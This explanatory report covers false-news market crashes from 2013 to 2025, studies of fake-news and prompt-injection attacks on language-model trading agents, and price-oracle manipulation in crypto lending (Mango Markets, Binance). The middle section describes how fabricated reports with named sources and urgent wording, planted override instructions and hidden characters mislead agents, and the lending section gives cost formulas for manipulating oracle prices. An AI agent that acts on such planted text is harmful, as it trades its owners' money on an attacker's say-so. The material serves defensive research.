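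Market analyst Larry Tabb told the CFTC meeting that firms traded automatically on keywords in paid news feeds. Publishers had structured these feeds for machines, and the feeds came with years of past data for testing. Twitter was harder to use because a program had to identify the writer and interpret the message. Tabb expected that the same false report on a paid feed would have had a much more severe effect. Keith Fishe, another participant, thought that automated trading on such feeds was mostly limited to economic figures, because programs made too many mistakes with ordinary prose.

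Firms could guard against false reports by waiting for a second source, but the first clear denial came 132 seconds after the tweet, an extremely long time in automated trading. A firm that waits that long for every report will react late to all the true ones. Silence from other sources in the first few seconds also doesn't prove much, because someone has to be first to report a real explosion.

Some firms had found a compromise. According to Rogow, their programs compared a tweet with dozens of other signals, including reports from other verified sources, where people were tweeting from and whether tweets on the subject were clustering. A real explosion in central Washington would quickly produce posts from people nearby. When these signals did not appear, automatic cut-offs stopped the programs from trading, and the firms avoided the crash.

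The number of shares and the fall in prices were much weaker corroboration than they seemed. Twitter users shared the false report about 4,000 times in under five minutes, according to R&D World's *With One False Tweet, Computer-based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (2015), but every copy came from the same hijacked account. Some of the programs Rogow describes also checked whether prices were moving. Prices were falling because the first traders had sold in response to the tweet, so a program that took the fall as confirmation would have counted the tweet twice.

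### Who sold

News reports quickly blamed automated trading. Rogow states as fact that a keyword program, probably run by a small firm, set off the fall, and that faster programs then sold as the price fell. But the article presents no trading records, and regulators have never publicly identified the sellers. Some of Rogow's sources were companies that sold trading software or social media data, so they had some reason to emphasise what such programs could do.

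The best evidence against that account is the delay between the tweet and the market's reaction. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Gandel that the first high-frequency firms did not react until 15 seconds after the tweet, although most trading programs respond within milliseconds. Hunsader concluded that people probably made the first trades and that programs that follow prices joined in once the selling began. Fishe also told the CFTC meeting that the gap between the tweet and the trade that moved the market was too long for a program trading directly on Twitter.

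The fifteen-second delay makes it unlikely that the fastest traders were reading Twitter directly, but it does not show whether a person or a machine sold first. A person could easily have read one sentence and pressed a button in that time. The first seller could also have been a slower program, or one that received the tweet through another company's alert service.

In *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, the media scholars Karppi and Crawford studied how commentators explained the event. They distinguish programs that search Twitter for meaning from programs that trade shares, and argue that the danger comes from connecting the two. A rumour spreading among people can then pass into automated trading, where it spreads further and faster. The Wire's *Collidoscope* summarises two routes they consider. In one, a service such as Dataminr turns the tweet into an alert for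 its customers. In the other, trading programs scan Twitter themselves.

Karppi and Crawford say that the speed of the event and the secrecy of the programs make it difficult to claim that tweets drove the trading algorithms. Their evidence is also mostly commentary, which is not enough to establish who sold. Karppi told R&D World that the algorithms had worked as designed and that it was a mistake to call the event a system failure. This seems right for the keyword programs Rogow describes, whose design was the problem. Programs that only followed prices would have responded the same way to any sudden fall, whether or not a tweet caused it.

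### Selling and the withdrawal of buyers

Prices can fall without much selling. If the traders offering to buy at $10.00 cancel their orders and offer $9.90 instead, the price drops by 1% before anyone has sold a share. These traders may have no view on whether the news is true and may only want to avoid buying from someone who knows more.

Baldauf and Mollner found signs of such withdrawals in Toronto. They compared brokers with fast-trading clients to brokers with slower clients in two phases after the tweet, the first ending at 1:08:10 and the second at 1:10:00, just before the denials. Relative to a slower broker's, a faster broker's waiting orders took part in about 12 fewer lots per second in the first phase than before the tweet, and about 46 more in the second (a lot is usually 100 shares). This fits a pattern in which fast traders cancelled their old offers, left slower traders to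 buy at outdated prices, and then returned with lower offers ahead of everyone else.

The results come from a single day, and only two of the 90 brokers in the data ranked near the top for speed. Other evidence is consistent with the results, however. The spread on the S&P 500 fund, which had nearly always been one cent, sometimes widened after the tweet. Hunsader estimated that 20% of trading volume in the US market disappeared within 20 seconds, a faster drop than in the crash of 2010.

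Bryan Durkin of CME described a calmer market in E-mini futures, where prices fell quickly but one step at a time, with plenty of buyers along the way. He said the exchange's automatic pause did not activate because there was no sudden gap in prices. CME had an interest in giving this account, but the small size of the fall supports it. Buyers in 2013 lowered their bids rather than leaving the market, as many had in 2010.

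### Two later episodes

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a probably AI-generated image that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Accounts with blue ticks shared it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed, and so did the Russian state broadcaster RT. A blue tick had once meant that Twitter had confirmed the identity of a prominent user, but by then anyone could buy one by subscription. The S&P 500 fell by 0.2% to 0.3% in about four minutes and had recovered a few minutes later. The local fire department denied the explosion at about 10:27, well after prices had recovered. Traders seem to have noticed that nobody else in a busy area was reporting an explosion.

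In the third case, prices rose. On 7 April 2025, US shares were falling sharply because of President Donald Trump's new tariffs. That morning a television interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, about a 90-day pause, and Hassett said the president would decide. Shortly after 10:10, accounts on X (formerly Twitter) claimed that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The television channel CNBC put the claim in an on-screen banner, and the news agency Reuters then published it, citing CNBC.

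The S&P 500 had been down as much as 4.7% earlier that morning. By about 10:18 it was up 3.4%, although some of that rise may have come before the false report. About 15 minutes later, the White House called the report fake news, and most of the gain disappeared. CNBC acknowledged that it had broadcast unconfirmed information, and Reuters withdrew its story.

| | April 2013 | May 2023 | April 2025 |
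|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Hijacked account of a news agency | False image, shared by accounts with paid ticks and by RT | Posts on X, then CNBC, then Reuters |
| Move in US shares | Down about 1% | Down 0.2% to 0.3% | From a steep loss to a gain of 3.4% |
| Duration | About 5 to 10 minutes | Less than 10 minutes | About half an hour |
| What ended it | Denials by two reporters | Lack of corroboration; the official denial came later | White House denial |

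At the CFTC meeting in 2013, panellist Evelyn Fuhrer said the market was lucky that the hackers used only one feed and that other news sources did not repeat the story. In 2025 other sources did repeat the claim, without any hacking. A program that required two reputable sources before trading would have accepted it, because both CNBC and Reuters had reported it. But Reuters was relying on CNBC, and the claim had no independent support.

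The type of claim also affected how long the error lasted. Anyone near the White House or the Pentagon could see that the building was intact. A claim about what a president is considering is much harder for outsiders to check, and this one was also plausible. Two days later Trump did pause most of the higher tariffs for 90 days, except those on China, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%.

### Whether a quick recovery makes false news harmless

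Some people at the CFTC meeting were fairly relaxed about the tweet. John Lothian, who publishes a newsletter on the futures industry, said a fall of only 1% was "pretty good considering" and that the traders who had acted on a single tweet had learned a valuable lesson. A reasonable argument supports this position. If a real attack would have lowered prices by 5%, and traders thought there was a one-in-five chance the report was true, a fall of 1% would have been about right. On this view, traders discounted a doubtful report, and prices recovered when better information arrived.

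The recovery helped investors who held their shares throughout, but not those who sold near the bottom. The clearest victims would have been investors whose stop orders triggered automatic sales. Suppose an investor owned 1,000 shares priced at $100, and a stop order at $99.20 sold them at $99.10 during the fall. Buying them back at $100 a few minutes later would have cost $900 more than the sale brought in. In the statement *Meltdown Moments*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2013) claims that some people undoubtedly lost money this way and could not get back into the market, but gives no figures. Nobody seems to have published a count of those affected.

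In April 2025, the losers included people who bought during the false rally. Anyone who bought an S&P 500 fund at the day's peak and sold at the close, when the index was down 0.2%, lost about 3.5%.

Chilton also thought that high-frequency traders had probably made money both as prices fell and as they recovered. The Toronto data suggest that their advantage was real but small, at least when they were supplying offers to other traders. Baldauf and Mollner estimate that a faster broker gained 0.79 Canadian dollars per second relative to a slower one, or about 110 dollars over the 140 seconds they studied. They valued each trade at the price just before the first denial. Their results therefore count a slow trader who bought at an outdated price as having lost money, even though the trader could have recovered the loss by keeping the shares for a few more minutes.

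Someone who knew in advance that the report was false could have made far more. Each E-mini contract pays $50 per index point, so selling one at 1573 and buying it back at 1557 would have earned $800. A trader with 1,000 contracts and perfect timing could have made $800,000 on the fall and the same again on the recovery, before costs. The quick recovery helps such a trader because it is a second, fairly predictable price move.

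There is no public evidence that the hackers traded on their tweet, and Fuhrer thought they were probably not the people who profited. Irene Aldridge, another panellist, suggested that regulators look for traders who repeatedly profit from such events. This could expose a habitual manipulator, but it would miss someone who did it only once and would also flag honest fast traders, who tend to make money whenever prices move sharply.

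## Fake-news tests on trading agents built from language models

Unlike the keyword programs of 2013, a trading agent built on a large language model reads whole sentences from almost any source, so it can respond to events that no programmer listed in advance. For the same reason, an ordinary sentence from an unknown account may be enough to mislead it. Since late 2025, several research groups have measured how often this happens, all in historical or simulated markets.

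### From prices and text to an order

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a simple trading agent in 130 lines of code. For each decision, the agent sends a language model one message containing recent prices and trading volume, indicators computed from them such as moving averages, the shares the agent already owns, the money it can spend and a block of news text. Fixed instructions tell the model to follow price trends. The model replies with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares and two prices at which to close the position later, one to take a profit and one to limit a loss. Nothing outside the model checks the news before the agent trades.

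Small investors could use such agents by 2026. According to Wang and Saxena, the US broker Robinhood began a trial that lets customers connect other companies' AI agents to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com introduced their own services. Their earlier paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, puts the number of agent-run Robinhood accounts at more than 150,000 by September 2026. That figure does not show how many of the agents trade on news or how much money they control.

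### An attacker who can only post

The attacker in Wang and Saxena's tests has only a public social media account. The attacker cannot see the agent's model or instructions, and cannot take over a news agency's account the way the hackers did in 2013. The tests assume that the attacker's post reaches the agent's news text, which is plausible for an agent that collects posts from the open web but less so for one that reads only a paid newswire.

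The researchers wrote 62 short false messages and tested them on 15 US shares, in about 10,000 decisions. Most of the decisions came from GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. Their main measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = runs in which the false message changed the decision / all runs with a false message

A run counts as a success if the action or the number of shares differs from what the agent would have done without the message. In 95% of successes, the action itself changed. The researchers repeated 150 decisions with no false message, and none changed, so random variation does not explain the results. They did not test whether adding a harmless block of text would also change some decisions.

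False information changed the decision in 62% of 3,750 runs. Planted instructions, such as an order to ignore earlier rules, did so in 14% of 3,000 runs. Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's task: an instruction to abandon the trading policy conflicts with that policy, while a false news report is the kind of input the model is meant to use under it. A quarter of the planted instructions targeted software tools that this agent did not have. Excluding them raises the figure to 16%, still far below 62%.

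Other tests only partly support it. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Track or Follow?*, built a system that chooses a weekly portfolio from 100 large US companies. Planted instructions never got the attacker's target share into the portfolio, but fabricated facts did in 22.5% of cases and fake press releases in 31.5%. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found instead that instructions hidden in social media posts worked in 24% to 30% of cases and fabricated news in 19% to 22%. Their system used a different model, GPT-4.1, and had a separate agent read each type of source. Resistance to planted instructions therefore seems to depend on the system, and none of the three tests found resistance to false facts.

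In Wang and Saxena's tests, the success rate also varied between shares, from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. This was partly because of what the agent had planned to do. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. In the second case, the real indicators in the same message supported buying, so the agent had evidence to weigh against the fake ones.

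A cautious trading setting lowered the attacks' average success rate from 70% to 28%. It stopped every attack on three of the five shares tested but left the success rate for the other two at 70%. The strongest false report still succeeded every time alongside up to 240 other headlines, although those headlines were about the market in general and none contradicted the false claim. Reports that named the wrong company changed only 7% of decisions.

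### Named sources and urgent wording

Two invented reports, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about accounting fraud, changed the agent's decision in every run on all 15 shares. If the shares count as 15 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as low as 78%.

Wang and Saxena then changed the wording of the arrest report. When they removed either the named source or the urgent wording, success fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Describing a report as unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%. The model seems to have responded to signs of credibility that any writer can add. The 2013 hackers had to control AP's account to benefit from its reputation, but here the attacker could simply name an authority in the text.

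The fall to zero comes from one report about one share, with five runs for each version. This is enough to show that wording can determine the outcome, but too little to estimate how often it does.

False reports of regulatory or legal action succeeded in 67% of runs, compared with 26% for vague claims about a share's momentum. This is slightly encouraging for defenders because an agent can check the more successful type of report against a regulator's decision or a company filing, while there is no official record of market sentiment.

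### Larger and newer models

A larger model was less vulnerable to some kinds of false information. When five of the strongest messages were tested on five shares, their average success rate fell from 65% for GPT-4o-mini to 44% for GPT-4o. Fake indicators and false claims of agreement among several sources stopped working on GPT-4o. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the larger model detecting contradictions with the real indicators in the same message. Invented facts, which contradicted nothing in the model's input, still succeeded in 93% of runs.

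GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, was no better overall, at 45%. The most serious invented facts had no effect on its decisions about the two shares in which it had no position, but often affected its decisions about the other three. Fake indicators changed 60% of its decisions but none of GPT-4o's.

In all these tests, the researchers placed the false item after the real news and marked it as adversarial. In another experiment, with twelve messages and three shares, they put the same kind of item first and presented it as an ordinary headline.

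| Model | False item labelled | False item unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A buyer who had seen only the labelled test would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. The item's position changed along with its label, so the experiment cannot show which made the difference. The twelve messages were the ones that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, and average messages would probably have been less effective. GPT-5's 45% comes from labelled messages, so its rate in an ordinary news feed could well be higher.

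*Fake News, Real Crashes* is a preprint, and the models it tested are behind the current frontier. It also fixed its messages in advance, so an attacker who adapted them to the agent's responses might do better. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested three newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold an entire position after one fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release from 2000 that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes. The weakness has therefore persisted beyond at least one generation of models, but none of these tests covers the strongest models now available.

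### Why a filter cannot rely on the text alone

Many defences for language models look for instructions hidden in the input. Before using an article, Feng and colleagues' system has the model check whether the text tries to instruct an AI reader. This check and a similar one for promotional language reduced the success rate of one kind of planted instruction from 5.6% to zero. Fabricated facts succeeded in 22.5% of cases with or without the checks, because they contained no instructions.

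A filter that examines only the wording of news reports cannot always distinguish true ones from false ones. The first true report of a chief executive's arrest might use the same words as a false report written a week earlier, and the filter would have to treat both the same way.

Let *T* be the share of false reports that a filter blocks and *F* its false alarm rate, the share of genuine reports that it blocks. If true and false reports are written in the same way, *T* equals *F* for every possible filter. Among 1,000 urgent reports, 20 of them false, a filter that blocked 18 of the false ones would on average also block 882 of the 980 true ones. More generally,

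*T* − *F* ≤ *d*

where *d* measures how much the two kinds of text differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If *d* is 0.1 and the owner accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, the filter can catch at most 15% of false reports.

In practice, the size of *d* depends on the attacker's skill. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automatically rewrote real Bitcoin news into misleading versions and kept only those that stayed close to the original and that a detector did not flag. Without this selection, the share of changed decisions fell from 27% to 18%. A filter can therefore catch careless attacks, but an attacker with a similar filter can use it to choose better messages.

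Text filters are more promising against the attack tested in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov. As Wang and Saxena describe it, the attacker replaced letters in headlines with lookalike characters and added text that human readers could not see. Software can detect unusual characters and hidden text without checking whether the story is true, but it would not flag a false sentence written in ordinary, visible characters.

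Wang and Saxena did not train and test a filter, so they base their argument on the similarity between true and false reports and on the experiment with wording. The words that made the false report effective are also common in real breaking news, so a filter that removed them would make the agent miss real events. They therefore recommend that anyone proposing a defence state how many attacks still succeed at a fixed false alarm rate, because otherwise a filter that blocked all news would appear perfect. To do better, a defence needs evidence from outside the text, such as an official filing or an independent source.

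### Several agents instead of one

Many trading systems divide the work among several language-model agents. Wang and Saxena tested whether more agents catch more errors by comparing three arrangements, each ending with the same trading agent. They used eight shares and one message from each of five kinds of false information, and ran each combination five times.

| Arrangement | How it works | Decisions changed |
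|---|---|---|
| One agent | Reads the news and trades | 75% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader | 28% |
| Aggregator | Three analysts work separately, and an aggregator combines their reports for the trader | 9% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views in two rounds, and the trader reads the whole debate | 74% |

In the aggregator arrangement, one analyst looked at the company's finances, one at price indicators and one at market sentiment. The aggregator compared the false claim with the other assessments and the real indicators. The trader then received a cautious summary instead of the original report and usually did not act on the false claim.

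In the debate, the analysts read one another's answers and discussed the false claim over two rounds. By the end, the trader saw three analysts who appeared to agree. But all three had taken the claim from the same news feed, so their agreement added no evidence, as with CNBC and Reuters in April 2025. The false story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run of all three arrangements, so the arrangements differed in whether the trader acted on it.

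A system that rarely trades would also score well on this measure. The researchers therefore compared each arrangement's decisions with those it made without false news. The rates became 31% for the chain, 10% for the aggregator and 84% for the debate. This check is weak, though, because without false news the single agent and the aggregator each traded only one of the eight shares. The researchers also did not test true reports of dramatic events. An aggregator that turns every alarming report into a cautious summary would resist false reports of arrests but would also be slow to act on true ones.

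Na and colleagues obtained less favourable results for aggregation. They gave one of three analysts material that was one-tenth false, and counted an attack as successful only when the system took the action the attacker wanted. Their nearest equivalent to Wang and Saxena's aggregator was a single agent that combined the three analysts' reports. With GPT-4.1, attacks on this agent succeeded in 6% to 21% of cases when the goal was a sale and 24% to 33% when it was a purchase. With Qwen3, the rates for purchases were 67% to 86%, although from a small number of cases. The 9% therefore applies to one particular system and should not be expected from aggregation in general.

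Majority voting was even less consistent. With GPT-4.1, attempts to cause a sale succeeded in less than 2% of cases, but attempts to cause a purchase succeeded in 44% to 51%. Two votes out of three decide the outcome, so one misled analyst is harmless if the other two agree on something else. But on about 45% of the days when the decision was not already to buy, at least one honest analyst favoured buying, so one false vote was enough to cause a purchase. When the attacker misled two of the analysts, the success rate rose to about 69%.

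Separate agents also provide no protection if an attacker reaches the last one. In the same study, tampering with the input of the risk manager, the agent that made the final decision, succeeded in 95% to 99% of cases. This attack requires access to the system itself, which someone who can only post does not have.

### The time that checks take

Wang and Saxena argue that the main obstacle to better checks is the demand for speed, which is why people use these agents at all. News loses value to a trader within seconds or minutes, so the delay from a check can remove the advantage of acting quickly. An owner therefore has good reason to choose a small model that answers in one step, and such models are also ten to a hundred times cheaper per decision than the most capable ones. The aggregator arrangement needs at least three model calls in succession. If each took two seconds, the decision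 would take six seconds instead of two. Waiting for a second source can take minutes, as it did in 2013.

This argument assumes that there is an advantage to protect, which Feng and colleagues give reasons to doubt. They had a language model judge whether each of 27,556 news items was good or bad for a large US company. They then measured the rank correlation between its judgements and the company's share returns, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.119 over the day of the event and the next trading day, but only 0.023 when they measured returns from the first trade after publication. One reason is that 72% of the earnings stories in their data appeared after the company's official filing, typically about half an hour later.

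An agent that reads such stories has already missed most of the price movement, so it would lose little by taking a minute to check them. It also has little to gain from trading on them. In the weekly system, adding the model's judgements to a version that used only numerical data brought no detectable benefit. A genuine first report of an event may be worth more, but it is also the hardest kind to confirm.

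A trading system can resist false news because it doesn't use the news. In another version tested in the same study, the model answered a single question about all of a company's news for the week. Attacks succeeded in only 0.1% of cases, because the system had learned from past data not to treat a favourable answer as a reason to buy. When the researchers reversed that rule, the success rate rose to 21.9%.

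### Changed decisions and lost money

False news that changes an agent's decisions does not necessarily cost the owner money. In Wang and Saxena's replay of two months of prices for six shares, each account had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A false report typically caused an order worth about $16,000. Repeated false good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average, mainly because shares in the chip maker Micron rose. Repeated false bad news cost them $309. Whether the trades made money depended on the market, so an owner who looked only at the balance might not notice that an attacker was in effect choosing them.

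In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed one month of trading in about 100 US shares and replaced news and social media posts about selected companies with a coordinated false story. An agent that chose its own tools earned 11.59% with genuine news, 7.81% with no news and 5.26% with the false story. But the agent at times had almost 80% of its money in one share, so a few bets may account for most of the difference.

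*TradeTrap* also reports a 61% loss after the researchers altered what another agent read about its own holdings, rather than the news. The agent kept selling shares it did not have, so its bet against a rising market grew. That agent follows a fixed sequence of steps, and it earned 5.83% when it read the false story. The effect of the story is unknown because the results table includes no run of the same agent with genuine news, though Yan and colleagues present the gain as a sign of stability.

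The table compares the designs. Its figures for Na and colleagues cover false news and planted instructions in social media posts.

| Test | What the attacker could change | Data | Decisions changed | Effect on returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Public posts | 15 US shares; 6 for returns | 62% | From a $309 loss to a $1,309 gain on $10,000 |
| Yan and colleagues | News and social media feeds | About 100 US shares, one month | Not given | From 11.59% to 5.26% |
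| Liu and colleagues | News and the agent's instructions | Bitcoin, 60 days in 2023 | 27% | From 23.50% to 22.27% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | One day of headlines | Nine models that score news | Not given | Up to 17.7 percentage points less a year |
| Na and colleagues | A tenth of one analyst's sources | Four US shares and Bitcoin, three months | 19–30% | 1 to 12 percentage points less, depending on the arrangement |

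The attack in *AutoRedTrader* requires more access than posting fake news does, because it also alters the agent's instructions to encourage errors such as overconfidence. Even so, it changed only 16 of 60 decisions. When the researchers gave the agent a summary of past price patterns to compare with the news, the number fell to 11. This suggests that market data can act as a check on fake news, but a difference of five decisions in one market is weak evidence. Other attack methods in the same test raised the agent's return, in one case to 52.73%, so returns over two months are a poor measure of how well an attack worked.

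Similarly, Na and colleagues found that tampering with the risk manager changed 97% of decisions, but the median successful attack had no effect on the final value of a $100,000 portfolio. For example, a false order to buy does not change the portfolio if the system already owns the share.

### Many agents making the same trade

A $16,000 order is trivial in the market for a large company's shares, but thousands of agents may read the same post and respond alike. If all 150,000 of Robinhood's agent-run accounts placed such an order for the same share, the orders would total $2.4 billion, more than half the value of the futures sale that preceded the crash of May 2010. This is an extreme upper limit, since the accounts differ in size, sources and holdings. Wang and Saxena did not model how the agents' own orders would move prices.

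*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests fake news on trading agents in a simulated market, where the agents make decisions that the researchers had measured in real language models. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. The agents also did damage without false news. When 400 agents used a model that tended to sell as prices fell, a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%.

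US price bands did not trigger a trading pause in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline. The crashes disappeared when the researchers added either firm loss limits outside the model or automatic halts that could freeze the agents' orders without waiting for a model. None of the seven published trading systems whose code they inspected enforces such a loss limit. None of the fifteen designs they reviewed both records where news came from and compares it with other sources.

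The figure of 400 applies only to that simulated market and cannot be used to estimate how many agents would endanger a real one. The outcome also depends on how similarly the agents behave. In 2013 many traders were still willing to buy, but agents built from language models may vary less in how they react. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a study in which ten AI forecasters provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and another in which more capable models acted more alike. If that holds in real markets, more capable models could make shared mistakes rarer but larger.

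After a trade based on false news, the owner also has to find the item that caused it, or the agent may act on that item again. Feng and colleagues designed their system to limit, through ordinary code, how far any text can change the portfolio, and to record how much each news item contributed to a decision. In 88% of successful attacks, the planted item ranked first in that record.

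## Manipulated prices in automated lending

Lending programs also act on prices that nobody has checked. If a price is wrong, they can lend money they will never get back, or sell the collateral of borrowers who have kept to the terms of their loans. In October 2022 a trader raised the price of a little-traded token and took about $110 million from a lending platform. Three years later, the prices of three tokens collapsed on a single exchange, which led its software to sell customers' holdings.

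### How a lending program uses a price

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and it can also run programs. Some of these programs take deposits and lend them to anyone who pledges enough collateral, usually another cryptocurrency. The program cannot pursue a borrower who disappears, so the collateral is its only protection. It values the collateral using a price feed called an oracle. If the price falls too far, the program typically lets an outsider repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount, in a forced sale called a liquidation. No person reviews the price before the program lends or liquidates.

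Companies that run cryptocurrency lending on their own computers follow similar rules. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) gives one company's terms in *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries*. A customer can borrow 78% of the collateral's value, must add collateral when the loan reaches 85% of that value, and loses the collateral at 91%. With $100 of collateral, the loan is $78, and the company sells the collateral once its value falls about 14%, to $85.71. The value can then fall another 9% before it no longer covers the loan.

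If an automated lender prices collateral too high, a borrower can take out more than the collateral is worth and never repay. A sound borrower loses the collateral if its price is 14% too low. *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) proves in a formal model that anyone with enough money to move the price can carry out either attack.

Some feeds take their prices from automated market makers, which are pools of two assets that trade with anyone according to a formula. In the simplest design, the product of the two quantities stays constant and the price is their ratio. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give the cost of multiplying this price by *r*:

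money needed = *y*(√*r* − 1)

loss = *y*(√*r* + 1/√*r* − 2)

where *y* is the amount of dollars in the pool at the start. The loss counts the tokens the attacker has bought at their true value. In a pool with $10 million in dollars, doubling the price takes $4.1 million and loses $1.2 million.

An attacker loses much less if they can sell the tokens back before anyone else trades. On a blockchain, one transaction can contain the purchase, the loan and the sale, so nobody can trade in between. In a worked example in *ACon²* (2022), an attacker pushes the price of the cryptocurrency ether (ETH) to $1,733 and borrows $433,333 against 375 ETH, about four times the normal amount. The attacker then sells ether to restore the old price. Trading fees are the main remaining cost, and *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) finds that manipulative trading around a liquidation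 is unprofitable above a certain fee.

### Mango Markets, October 2022

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. Its own token, MNGO, traded in small volumes at about 4 cents. On 11 October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two accounts there. One account sold the other roughly 480 million contracts that followed MNGO's price, so if the price rose, the second account would gain what the first one lost.

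Eisenberg then bought MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied Mango's price feed, and the price rose more than tenfold within about half an hour. A rise of 50 cents gave the second account a paper profit of about $240 million. Mango accepted unrealised profits as collateral, so he borrowed other cryptocurrencies against it and withdrew them, taking $110 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The price then fell back, leaving the platform with loans that nobody would repay. Eisenberg later returned about $67 million under an agreement with the platform's users, so the final loss was over $40 million.

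The feed accurately reported the prices at which MNGO traded, but nobody could have sold a large holding anywhere near them. The three exchanges showed similar prices only because one buyer was active on all of them, so the similarity was not corroboration. Half an hour was long enough for a person to notice a tenfold rise, but the program could pay out the loan without anyone's approval.

Eisenberg said publicly that he had made the trades, so the criminal case was mainly about whether they were illegal. His lawyers called them a "successful, legal trading strategy" that Mango allowed, while prosecutors said he knew he was committing crimes (Blockworks, *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial*). In April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (Blockworks, *Crypto trader convicted in $110M Mango Markets fraud trial*).

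On 23 May 2025 the judge overturned all three convictions. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), the government had not sufficiently linked the trading to New York, where it brought the case, and had not proved the false statement that wire fraud requires. The first reason leaves open whether the trades were criminal manipulation, and prosecutors could retry the two charges overturned on that ground. The second suggests that wire fraud may be hard to prove when a program lends based on a price and the borrower has made no false statement to it.

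The ruling does not make everything a program permits legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court did not consider Mango's rules relevant to Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reported that prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal in early 2026. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled by early October 2026.

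### The liquidations of 10 and 11 October 2025

At 20:50 UTC on 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened 100% tariffs on China. Cryptocurrency prices fell steeply, and exchanges liquidated (forcibly closed) the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* puts the total size of these positions at more than $19 billion in about a day, though the money lost on them was probably much less. BIS treats the $19 billion as a lower bound, because exchanges report only one or two liquidations per second.

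Binance, the largest exchange, runs its lending on its own computers rather than on a blockchain, but its software also liquidates automatically. Customers had pledged USDe, WBETH and BNSOL as collateral, and all three tokens fell much further on Binance than the assets behind them. USDe is meant to trade at one dollar. WBETH represents ether that earns interest through Binance, and BNSOL does the same for SOL, Solana's currency. The lowest Binance prices come from 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility*, and the outside price of USDe comes from The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy*.

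| Token | Lowest price on Binance | Price for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| USDe | $0.65 | $0.99 on the exchanges Curve and Uniswap |
| WBETH | $430.65 | $3,435, the lowest price of ether |
| BNSOL | $34.90 | $168.79, the lowest price of SOL |

A notice from Binance (2025) helps explain why its software accepted such prices. The index for WBETH weighted the token's dollar price on Binance at 20% and its price in ether, also on Binance and converted into dollars, at 80%. A wave of selling on Binance lowered both. Lower index prices then reduced the value of customers' collateral, which led to more forced sales and still lower prices.

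Binance had already recognised the danger and announced on 6 October that it would value WBETH and BNSOL by the amount of ether or SOL that holders could redeem them for. The crash came before the change took effect, and Binance brought it forward to 11 October.

If Binance's times are right, the local collapse did not start the wider crash. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reported the company's statement that the market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC and the severe falls in the three tokens came after 21:36. A summary of Binance's account on MEXC, another exchange, says that about 75% of the day's liquidations had happened by then and that the index errors lasted until 22:15. It also describes a fault in Binance's asset transfer system between 21:18 and 21:51, which may have kept some traders from buying the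 cheap tokens.

The local prices could have deepened the crash, since about a quarter of the liquidations came later. BIS cites reports that liquidations linked to the three tokens cost customers $600 million. Binance paid $283 million in compensation within days, and Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports that Binance later offered customers and businesses a total of around $600 million.

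### Whether anyone intended the collapse

Nobody has shown publicly who or what pushed the three prices down. The main argument for an attack is the timing. According to wublock's *Is this crash an attack on Binance and a certain market maker?*, Binance had scheduled its index change for 14 October, so the announcement gave attackers eight days to exploit a known weakness.

An attacker would have needed more than the announcement. Blockworks' *Attack on Binance?*, which treats the idea as hypothetical, notes that the plan required a large holding to sell and knowledge that few buyers were left. The tariff news made buyers scarce, but an attacker would have needed to predict it or be ready to act within the hour. 1Token suggests the simpler explanation that one very large trader, or a chain of loans built on USDe, was liquidated.

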